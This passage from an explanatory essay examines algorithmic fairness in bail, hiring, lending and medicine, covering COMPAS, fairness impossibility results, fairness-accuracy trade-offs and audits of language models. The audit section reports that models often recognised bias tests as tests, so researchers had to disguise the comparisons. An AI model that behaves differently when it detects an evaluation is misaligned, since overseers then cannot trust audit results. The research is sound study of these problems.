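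Some evidence supports this approach. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a medical study in which automating some cases and leaving the rest to doctors was more accurate than using either alone. They also describe "learning to defer", in which developers train a model to hand over the cases that people are likely to judge better. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They warn that this comparison is exploratory, and only 3 of the 106 experiments in their 2024 review tested a division fixed in advance.

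Dividing cases between people and an algorithm works only if the agency knows which does better on which cases. In bail, Rambachan's results favour automating decisions about the safest and riskiest defendants and leaving the rest to judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched the Dane County data for a similar rule, and the best one they found would show judges the PSA only when the scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. That rule would prevent about one error per 100 cases, so dividing cases well can't do much for a tool that ranks people badly.

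A court could also leave discretion only to the 10% of judges who outperform the algorithm. That would be hard to do fairly, because estimates of individual judges' performance are noisy and the court would have to tell most of its judges that it trusted them less. It may be easier to find out which facts the best judges use and add them to the tool, as Angelova and colleagues suggest. Every defendant would then benefit from that information, including those who come before weaker judges.

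Another approach is to limit overrides. Allegheny County requires a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores. In the mid-Atlantic city, the officers who prepared reports for judges also needed a supervisor's approval before they could recommend departing from the algorithm. They recommended this in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. Requiring approval can keep overrides rare, but it does not balance them between detention and release. A stricter rule could allow an override only for a fact that someone else can check, such as a hospital admission or an error in the criminal record. This would still allow overrides in broken-leg cases but exclude most overrides based on hunches.

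Utah's pilot with Doctronic reduces human review in stages as evidence builds up. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 only afterwards. These stages can rule out common errors but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 clean cases, the limit falls to about 0.24%.

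Even those limits assume that the reviewers notice every mistake, and automation bias gives some reason to doubt that. If a physician approves 99 prescriptions out of 100, the system may be excellent, or the physician may have stopped looking closely. The state could find out by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue. This would test the reviewers much as the faulty scores tested the staff in Allegheny County.

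Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has been taking it. Bail decisions would be much harder to hand over this way. A judge who reviewed an algorithm's first 100 decisions could say whether they seemed reasonable, but the court would never learn how the people it jailed would have behaved if released.

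## What counts as discrimination by an algorithm

Premise 5 is that the algorithm treats groups no worse than the people who now decide do. Testing it requires defining what it means to treat a group worse, and American law has two definitions. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, and proving it generally takes evidence of intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than others, without a good enough reason for using it.

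Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, trace the disparate impact doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company had begun to require a high school diploma for promotion. It applied the rule equally to white and Black employees, but far fewer Black employees qualified, and a diploma had little or no bearing on job performance. The Court found the rule illegal whatever the company's motive. Later rulings added that even a rule that predicts performance can be illegal if the employer could reasonably reach the same goal with less disparity.

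### Removing race from the data

Risk tools in criminal justice don't use race as an input. They are group-blind, meaning that two people who differ only in race get the same score. This rules out the crudest kind of disparate treatment, but a developer who wanted to disadvantage a group could still use neighbourhood or some other stand-in for race. Group-blindness does even less to prevent disparate impact, which Duke Power's diploma rule had despite being group-blind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so a tool that adds points for youth will tend to give Black defendants higher scores.

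Leaving out a group variable can also harm the group that the omission was meant to protect. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that in Broward County, Florida, 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women rated high-risk. The vendor offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it. A judge who jailed everyone rated high-risk would therefore have jailed women who were, on average, less likely to reoffend than the men.

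### Measures of fairness and the COMPAS dispute

Researchers have instead tried to define fairness by comparing a tool's results across groups. The main measures are:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people with a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome in every group. For a yes-or-no flag, the nearest equivalent is predictive parity, which means that the same share of flagged people have the outcome in every group.
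- **Equal error rates:** every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.
- **Equal selection rates:** the tool flags, or the employer hires, the same share of every group.

In 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica applied measures like these to COMPAS. It had at least two years of records for 7,214 people whom Broward County had scored before trial, and it treated scores of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk. The figures below come from its counts.

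| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have had a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, pointed to the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races. By this measure, the tool was fair.

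Critics also said that ProPublica's cut-off was too low. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high-risk, Black defendants were still three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious problem, an error in building the dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The reoffending rates in the table are therefore too high, but the error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes a similar pattern in a separate tool, built only for research, that was about equally accurate across racial groups but more often misclassified Black defendants as high-risk.

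### Why the measures conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers because of arithmetic. Suppose a court uses a tool to predict reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

In group A, the tool correctly flags 300 people. They are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in all, including 200 false positives. In group B, it correctly flags 180 people and flags 300 in all, including 120 false positives.

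| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Will reoffend and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Will not reoffend but flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A person who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in group A. The court could raise the threshold for group A until the false positive rates matched, but it would then miss more of the people in that group who will reoffend. To match the rates and still keep all 300 correct flags, it could have only about 86 false positives in group A, which would require a much better tool for that group, one whose flags were right 78% of the time.

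Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Correctly flagged people make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged, and dividing the result by 1 − p, the share without the outcome, gives the FPR. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs have to differ.

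In the Broward County data, the odds of recidivism, p/(1 − p), were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if both groups had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. No scoring method can meet all three unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

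The core of the argument is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Then:

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If two groups have different base rates but the same x, they can have the same y only if prediction is perfect, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0. For example, if the base rates are 50% and 30% and x is 0.6 in both groups, y is 0.40 in the first group and 0.17 in the second.

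Kleinberg and colleagues show that a tool can approximately meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Criminal justice tools, with AUCs around 0.7, are far from perfect. The theorem also applies to the risk estimates judges make without a tool, so it gives no reason to prefer judges.

### Which measure should count

The case for calibration is that a score should mean the same risk for everyone. If a score of 6 meant a 60% risk for white defendants and a 45% risk for Black defendants, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. Stanford researchers quoted in *What is “Fair”?* (Wykstra, 2018) object to equalising error rates for a related reason. One way to equalise them is to give white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants, which they consider a violation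 of equal treatment.

ProPublica replied to Northpointe that a test can serve judges well and still look very different to the people it wrongly classifies. Chouldechova shows how to calculate the harm to them. If people with a higher-risk rating spend 60 more days in jail than everyone else, the racial gap in average jail time among people who would not have reoffended is 60 days multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With Broward County's gap of 21 percentage points, Black defendants in this group would spend nearly 13 more days in jail on average than white defendants. The same gap in false positive rates would not be a penalty if a higher-risk rating led to help instead of jail.

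The most serious objection to comparing error rates is that they depend on who else is in the group. Suppose police arrest another 500 people from group A for trivial offences. The tool flags none of them, and 50 reoffend. Group A now has 950 people who do not reoffend, up from 500, but still only 200 false positives, so its false positive rate falls from 40% to 21%. The tool looks much fairer because police arrested more people, even though it treats everyone it had already scored exactly as before.

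When two groups have different distributions of risk, applying the same threshold to everyone will typically produce different error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. A gap in error rates alone is therefore weak evidence of discrimination.

Calibration doesn't prove fairness either. Suppose a court gives every defendant the average risk for their group, 50% for group A and 30% for group B. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 40% the court would jail everyone in group A and nobody in group B. A milder form of this problem occurs whenever a tool leaves out facts that would identify the safer members of one group. Calibration also depends on the outcome being predicted. The hospital algorithm was well calibrated for cost but underestimated how ill Black patients were.

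Equal selection rates avoid the problem of a bad label because they don't depend on the outcome. Chouldechova considers them suitable for hiring or admissions, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. A court that jailed the same share of two groups with different risks would have to jail lower-risk people from one group than from the other.

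Statistics can show what each choice involves but not which choice is right. The statistician Richard Berk and co-authors, whom Wykstra quotes, call these trade-offs "matters of values and law" and want the people affected to settle them. So far lawmakers have mostly left them open. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) complain that the EU's AI Act demands both accuracy and protection against bias without ranking them, while regulators criticise companies for failing on whichever measure comes up. Bambauer and Zarsky propose that where the law sets no priority, an algorithm should count as fair enough if its developers weighed the trade-offs deliberately. That would give companies some certainty, but it would leave a public choice to the firm that sells the tool.

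### Judges and algorithms on the same measure

Premise 5 requires comparing an algorithm with the people it would replace. It doesn't require the algorithm to satisfy every measure, which no judge could do either. Arnold and colleagues provide one half of the comparison for New York City. They studied 595,186 bail cases that 268 judges heard from 2008 to 2013, and looked for racial gaps among defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. They estimated the missing outcomes much as the study of mid-Atlantic judges did.

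Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential to miss court or be arrested again, the gap was 4.2 points, or about 62% of the overall gap. At least 87% of judges showed a gap of this kind, and it tended to be larger among stricter judges and those who saw fewer Black defendants. Using a model, the researchers attribute this gap partly to racial bias and partly to statistical discrimination, or judging a person by the average risk of their group.

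*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) applies the same measure to a machine-learning model like the one in the New York bail simulation. The model did not use race. At the judges' overall release rate of 73%, its release rate would have been about 8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, nearly twice the judges' gap. A simpler regression in the style of the PSA had a gap of 6.7 points.

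By this measure, replacing the judges would have made discrimination worse. However, most of the algorithm's gap comes from defendants who would have missed court or been arrested again. The estimates imply that the algorithm would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would have done neither, the gap was clear only when the algorithm released relatively few people. Releasing risky white defendants more often than risky Black defendants is still unequal treatment, but it is different from jailing harmless people because of their race.

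Like error rates, this measure can also show a gap because the groups differ in risk. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 44% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released, so a single threshold would probably produce some gap even with an accurate tool. An algorithm that follows the record more consistently than judges do may produce a larger gap than they do. Some of the difference in risk may come from heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods.

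In the New York simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the gains were possible with African-Americans and Hispanics making up a smaller share of people in jail. This seems to suggest the opposite, but that share describes who is in jail, not how the court treats equally risky people. The simulation also shows what a city could achieve if it chose to, whereas the 8-point gap comes from an algorithm that nobody had adjusted for fairness.

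Adjusting the algorithm may be enough. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) traces the racial gap in predictions to inputs that differ between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Measuring and removing those differences eliminated the gap in the New York data. The predictions also became more accurate, because the method corrects for the missing outcomes of people in jail.

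In principle, judges' decisions can be corrected too. Arnold and colleagues simulated giving each judge separate release quotas for white and Black defendants, based on estimates of that judge's racial disparity, and found that this would essentially eliminate disparate impact. But such quotas treat people differently by race, which is the first kind of discrimination. A court would probably be more willing to change a formula than to impose quotas on its judges.

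### Whether algorithms are easier to audit

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that, with the right legal requirements, discrimination would be far easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. An auditor can change one input to an algorithm and run it again, or check which outcome its developers chose to predict. Nobody can show a judge the same defendant twice with only the race changed, which is partly why the New York researchers needed hundreds of thousands of cases.

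Outsiders' ability to examine an algorithm depends heavily on disclosure requirements. ProPublica got its COMPAS scores through a public records request in a state with strong open-records laws. In the Wisconsin case that allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing, the company that made the tool refused to disclose how it worked.

Language models have no fixed list of inputs to inspect, but they are easy to rerun, so auditors mostly test them the way researchers have long tested employers, with matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job adverts, giving one candidate in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

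GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose just the white candidate in 953 pairs and just the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. In an earlier field experiment at 108 of the largest US companies, employers favoured white names by 1.6 points. None of the 13 newer models clearly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (nearly twice the employers' gap), and most also favoured women. The newer models therefore don't seem to reproduce employers' bias against Black applicants, but some have a bias in the other direction.

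The model with that 3.01-point gap was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. In lending, it showed the opposite bias. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They paired each application with an otherwise identical copy that gave the details of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies.

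Two of the other three models also denied the originals more often, and Mistral-7B showed almost no gap. Even when a model denied both versions, it usually gave more reasons for denying the original, which would leave a real applicant with more to fix before reapplying. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them. All four models were small, and the prompts stated each neighbourhood's minority share outright, which a careful lender would leave out. The results are therefore weak evidence about the size of any gap in real lending, but good evidence that passing a hiring audit does not show a model is fair in mortgage decisions.

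Results can also change within a single task. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates produced racial and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. Simple anti-bias prompts did not fix this, but editing the parts of the models' internal calculations that correlated with race and gender typically brought the gaps below 1%. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of the job advert affected how six open models scored women and non-white candidates.

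Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, approved or ranked people whose names signalled race and gender in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect roughly equal to or larger than any racial effect in the study.

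Tests for bias can mislead because models can recognise them. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked later what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, which the models described as a test only 2% of the time. The researchers still found no clear racial difference. They could rule out a ranking penalty larger than about 0.05 places in hiring, but the lending and triage data were too noisy to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study.

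Changing only the name on an application mostly tests for disparate treatment. Arnold and colleagues note that such audits miss disparate impact that comes through other characteristics. A model may treat two names alike and still penalise a gap in employment, or a degree from a little-known university, more than the job justifies. To detect this, an employer would have to compare the model's ratings with how people from each group later performed, but it has performance records only for the people it hired.

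## Whether fairness between groups costs accuracy

In the New York bail data, removing the racial gap from an algorithm's predictions also made them more accurate. In other cases, narrowing a gap reduces accuracy. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups and a score that correctly gives each person's chance of repaying.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 20 |
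| 70% | 30 | 40 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |

The lender can make 70 loans. If it picks the applicants most likely to repay, everyone who gets a loan has a 90% chance of repaying, and it can expect 63 repayments. Only 20 of those loans go to group B. To make 35 loans to each group, the lender has to turn away 15 people from group A with a 90% chance of repaying and lend instead to 15 people from group B with a 70% chance. Each swap lowers expected repayments by 0.2, so the total falls to 60.

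The lender could also stop partway, with 30 loans to group B and 61 expected repayments. Options like these make up the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of rules that can't be made fairer without losing accuracy, or more accurate without losing fairness. (Fairness here means equal numbers of loans, which is only one of the competing definitions.)

If the lender can make 100 loans, it can lend to equal numbers from each group without reducing expected repayments. The first 70 loans go to the same people as before, and the other 30 go to people with a 70% chance of repaying, of whom there are 30 in group A and 40 in group B. The lender can expect 84 repayments whichever of them it chooses, so it can choose all 30 from group B and make 50 loans to each group. Two researchers could study the same applicants with the same definition of fairness and disagree about whether fairness reduces repayments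 because one assumed a larger budget.

### Different thresholds for different groups

With 70 loans, an equal split means that a 70% chance is enough for some people in group B, while some people in group A are turned down with a 90% chance. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that the best way to meet several common definitions of fairness is to use different thresholds for different groups. They measure the value of a bail rule as

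u = average of d × (p − c)

Here d is 1 if the court jails the defendant and 0 if it releases them, p is the probability that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the harm of jailing someone as a fraction of the harm of a violent crime. Jailing a defendant raises u only if p is greater than c, so the best rule applies the same threshold, c, to everyone. If the court has to jail the same share of each group, it should jail the riskiest people in each, which usually requires different thresholds. Equal false positive rates usually require them too. Different thresholds may be needed even if two groups have the same average risk, because one may have a larger share of high-risk people.

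To measure the trade-off, Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a model on 3,377 defendants from the Broward County data that ProPublica had compiled. They simulated jailing 30% of defendants under each of three fairness constraints and compared the results with those of a rule that aimed only to prevent violent crime.

| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of jailed defendants whom the safety-only rule would release |
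|---|---|---|
| Equal jailing rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal jailing rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

The safety-only rule jailed 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who had no violent re-arrest within two years, it jailed 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. A court therefore has to weigh a modest increase in violent crime against a large racial gap in who goes to jail. Using re-arrest to measure crime is also a serious weakness of these figures.

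### Making every group worse off

In the lending example, group B gains what group A loses, but sometimes neither group gains. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, work out when this happens. They call a rule more accurate if it makes fewer errors for both groups, and fairer if the two groups' error rates are closer together.

Whether fairness costs accuracy depends on the information available to the algorithm. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a hospital has a yes-or-no test that is right for 75% of Red patients and 67% of Blue patients. Following the test is the best policy for both groups, but it makes fewer errors for Red patients. If the hospital can't take group into account, it can narrow the gap only by ignoring the test for some patients in both groups.

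| Policy | Errors, Red | Errors, Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 25% | 33% |
| Toss a coin for a random half of patients | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Toss a coin for everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Toss a coin for a third of Red patients only | 33% | 33% |

Liang and colleagues call information like this group-skewed, because one group has fewer errors even under the policy that is best for the other. They prove that with group-skewed information, part of the frontier typically consists of policies that narrow the gap by making both groups worse off. If the hospital can take group into account, as in the last row, it can close the gap without harming or helping Blue patients.

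The alternative is group-balanced information, where the policy that is best for either group gives that group fewer errors than the other. For example, moving house often may be a good sign for high-income borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign for low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions. A lender that can't use income has to decide which group's pattern to follow, so one group gains at the other's expense. In this case, a policy that makes both groups worse off is never justified.

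Some people may still prefer equality even when it makes everyone worse off. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of participants had such preferences when dividing payoffs. That preference is hard to defend in medicine, where it would be much better to find a test that works well for Blue patients. Liang and colleagues note that the right new information can make a skewed set of inputs balanced, which removes any reason to harm both groups.

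Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020) describes a study in which researchers trained medical models to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, then applied several fairness corrections. The corrections made error rates or predictions more similar across groups but made the predictions less reliable. Nigam Shah, one of the researchers, warned that "you might actually make the algorithm worse for everybody." He suggested that hospitals also consider relying on doctors to ensure fair treatment, or abandoning the algorithm.

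### Why some studies find almost no cost

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes with too few places for everyone who might need them:

- mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, for people at risk of returning to jail
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
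- support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- help for American teachers whose crowdfunding appeals were likely to fail

In each case, the researchers wanted the programme to reach the same share of the people in need in every group. Their original models fell well short of this. In Kansas, for example, the share of people in need whom the model reached was about 50% higher among white people than among everyone else. To correct this, the researchers used past data to choose a separate threshold for each group, then tested the thresholds on later data. The gaps narrowed greatly, and the share of places that went to people in need never changed by more than 1 percentage point.

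Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested. When a programme has few places, the people just above and just below the cut-off may have almost the same risk, like the tied applicants in the lending example. The models may also have predicted about equally well for each group. They expect fairness to reduce accuracy more where a programme has more places or the data are much less informative about one group. The Broward County result is consistent with this, since that simulation jailed 30% of defendants, while the programme in El Salvador had places for only about 3% of students. But the two studies also used different definitions of fairness, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

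The loss of accuracy can also grow steeply as a gap between groups narrows. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports that on COMPAS data, a model could get up to a third closer to equal treatment of groups with almost no loss of accuracy, but most further improvements reduced accuracy sharply. On a standard dataset of American incomes, halving the disparity reduced accuracy by only 2%. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports that its method nearly halved the gap in false negative rates on COMPAS data, from 24 to 13 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.8%. Studies of partial improvements will therefore tend to find a much smaller loss of accuracy than studies that require full equality.

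A correction can widen the gap it is meant to close. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied one widely used correction to models in areas including lending, education and criminal justice. Where the groups' selection rates differed by more than 20 percentage points, the correction narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. Where they differed by less than 5 points, it widened the gap in 3 of 4 cases. All five failures with large gaps disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data that the model had not seen in training. Four cases are too few to say much about small gaps, but an organisation should test a correction on new data before relying on it.

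### Rules inside the frontier

All of this assumes that the organisation starts with the most accurate rule it could have. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) explains that a fairness requirement shrinks the set of models a developer may choose from, so the best remaining model can't be more accurate than the best in the full set. But if the current model isn't the best available, a different one may be both fairer and more accurate.

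Human decisions are often inside the frontier too. Suppose the lender's staff can recognise the applicants with a 50% chance of repaying, but can't tell a 90% chance from a 70% chance. If they lend to 70 of the other 140 applicants at random, group A will get 40 loans on average and group B will get 30.

| Method | Loans to A | Loans to B | Expected repayments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 | 30 | 56 |
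| Score, best applicants | 50 | 20 | 63 |
| Score, same split as staff | 40 | 30 | 61 |
| Score, equal split | 35 | 35 | 60 |

If the lender uses the score to pick the best applicants, premise 5 is false, because the algorithm treats group B worse than the staff did, giving it 10 fewer loans. With either of the other two splits, the premise is true and the lender still gets more repayments. So premise 5 can depend on how an organisation uses a score as well as on the score itself. Similarly, the New York bail algorithm had a larger racial gap than the judges until researchers corrected it.

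The largest study of rules inside the frontier concerns property tax. American counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value, and the estimates are often crude. Suppose an assessor values two houses at $200,000 each, but one is worth $100,000 and the other $300,000. The owner of the cheaper house pays twice as much tax as they should, while the other owner pays two-thirds of what they should. Information that distinguishes the houses will make the valuations more accurate and the tax fairer.

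Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, used records of 26 million property sales to test whether making valuations fairer between groups makes them less accurate. Replacing a model that used three facts about each property with one that used every fact available changed both accuracy and fairness significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and improved both in 907 of those. Adding public census data about neighbourhoods to counties' existing valuations changed both significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and improved both in 229 of those.

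This is strong evidence that many counties could do better on both aims, but it doesn't carry over easily to bail or hiring. Smith and colleagues define fairness as not overtaxing cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so a perfectly accurate valuation would also be fair. But judges who followed a perfectly accurate bail algorithm would still jail unequal shares of two groups if the groups' risks differed. Even in property tax, the two aims can conflict. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed against their valuations at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can correct errors while shifting more of the tax onto owners of cheap homes.

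### Less discriminatory alternatives

The frontier matters in American employment law, which can forbid even a predictive hiring test if the employer has a less discriminatory alternative. An employer using a rule inside the frontier has such an alternative by definition, provided that the law allows the employer to use it.

Ties also let a lender favor one group without losing accuracy. With 100 loans, the lender could give all 30 of the tied loans to group A, leaving group B with only 20 loans. It would still expect 84 repayments, as many as with 50 loans to each group, so a check of accuracy alone would not reveal the imbalance. Ties like this may be common. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites legal scholars who say that developers can almost always find several equally accurate models for the same problem.

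Setting a different threshold for each race may be illegal, so looking for different inputs, a better label or another model with similar accuracy is safer. Even then, an employer usually doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can't be sure what combinations of accuracy and fairness are possible.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) proposes a method for handling this problem when fairness means equal selection rates. The method considers every set of missing outcomes consistent with the records. If the current rule is inside the frontier under all of them, the method constructs one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If the current rule is on the frontier under even one set, the records can't show whether it is actually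 inside the frontier without further assumptions. The method is still theoretical, with software and real applications in progress.

### Whether biased labels create the trade-off

Estimates of how much fairness reduces accuracy depend on the label, the outcome recorded in the data. Suppose the 40 people in group B whom the score rates at 70% would really repay 90% of the time, but the lender's records miss some of their payments. An equal split of 70 loans would then produce 63 repayments, as many as lending to the people with the highest scores. The records would wrongly show 3 fewer repayments from the equal split.

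Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues on similar grounds that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, only a choice about what to measure. The hospital programme that used medical costs to select patients supports part of this argument. Predicting illness instead raised the share of Black patients selected, and whether that reduced accuracy depends on whether accuracy means finding expensive patients or sick ones.

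Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested the argument on COMPAS data. When they required a model to rate equal shares of Black and other defendants high-risk, its accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and by 4.5% for everyone else. But this test seems to have measured how well the model reproduced COMPAS's own ratings, so the drop is weak evidence of how well it predicts crime. They then used data on who reoffended within two years of leaving jail. The number of reoffenders the model missed fell from 63 to 2 among Black defendants and from 27 to 1 among everyone else. This doesn't by itself show that the predictions improved, because a rule that rated everyone high-risk would miss no reoffenders.

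Label bias is a good reason to distrust a particular estimate of the trade-off, but the trade-off can exist without it. In the original lending example, the chances of repayment are correct by assumption, and splitting 70 loans equally still results in 3 fewer repayments. Bias can also make the measured loss too small. If the records overstated how likely people in group B were to repay, an equal split would lose more repayments than estimated.

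Cofone also argues that some definitions of fairness, such as equal error rates, can't conflict with accuracy because they are about accuracy. But equal error rates can still be high. A hospital that tossed a coin for each patient would have the same error rates for every group and would be wrong about half its patients.

### When a biased person uses the prediction

The trade-off can change when an algorithm assists a person instead of replacing them. If the algorithm decides alone, making it group-blind ensures equal treatment of similar people but usually makes it somewhat less accurate. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that group-blindness can make treatment less equal when the algorithm assists someone with false beliefs about the groups.

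Suppose a manager believes that men score 10 points higher than women on a maths test, when women actually score 2 points higher. If the algorithm reports only that people of a certain age and education average 50, the manager may guess 55 for a man and 45 for a woman. If it instead reports separate averages of 49 for men and 51 for women, the manager has a reason to drop the false belief, and the guesses could become both more accurate and more equal.

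In an experiment, Gillis and colleagues asked people to estimate test-takers' maths scores from their age, gender and education. Each participant also saw the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants gave women lower estimates on average, although women had scored higher. When men and women had separate averages, there was no clear gap.

The results are preliminary, and the experiment involved estimates rather than real hiring decisions. Participants seem to have misunderstood how education and age relate to maths ability for each gender. This is subtler than simple prejudice, since they did not generally rate women below men with the same age and education. Still, the experiment gives organisations good reason to check final decisions for gaps between groups when people use a score, because a group-blind score doesn't guarantee fairer decisions.

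### How to weigh fairness against accuracy

An organisation on the frontier has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that it should add the two together with weights:

value = w₁ × u₁(accuracy) + w₂ × u₂(fairness)

The functions u₁ and u₂ describe how much each improvement matters, so a decision-maker can give less weight to further gains in fairness once a rule is already very fair. The sum can also include several measures of each aim.

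Kinney adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining people's preferences. Roughly, if each person and society as a whole consistently rank options with uncertain outcomes, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is, then society's preferences must be a weighted sum of individual ones. Kinney replaces the people with measures of accuracy and fairness.

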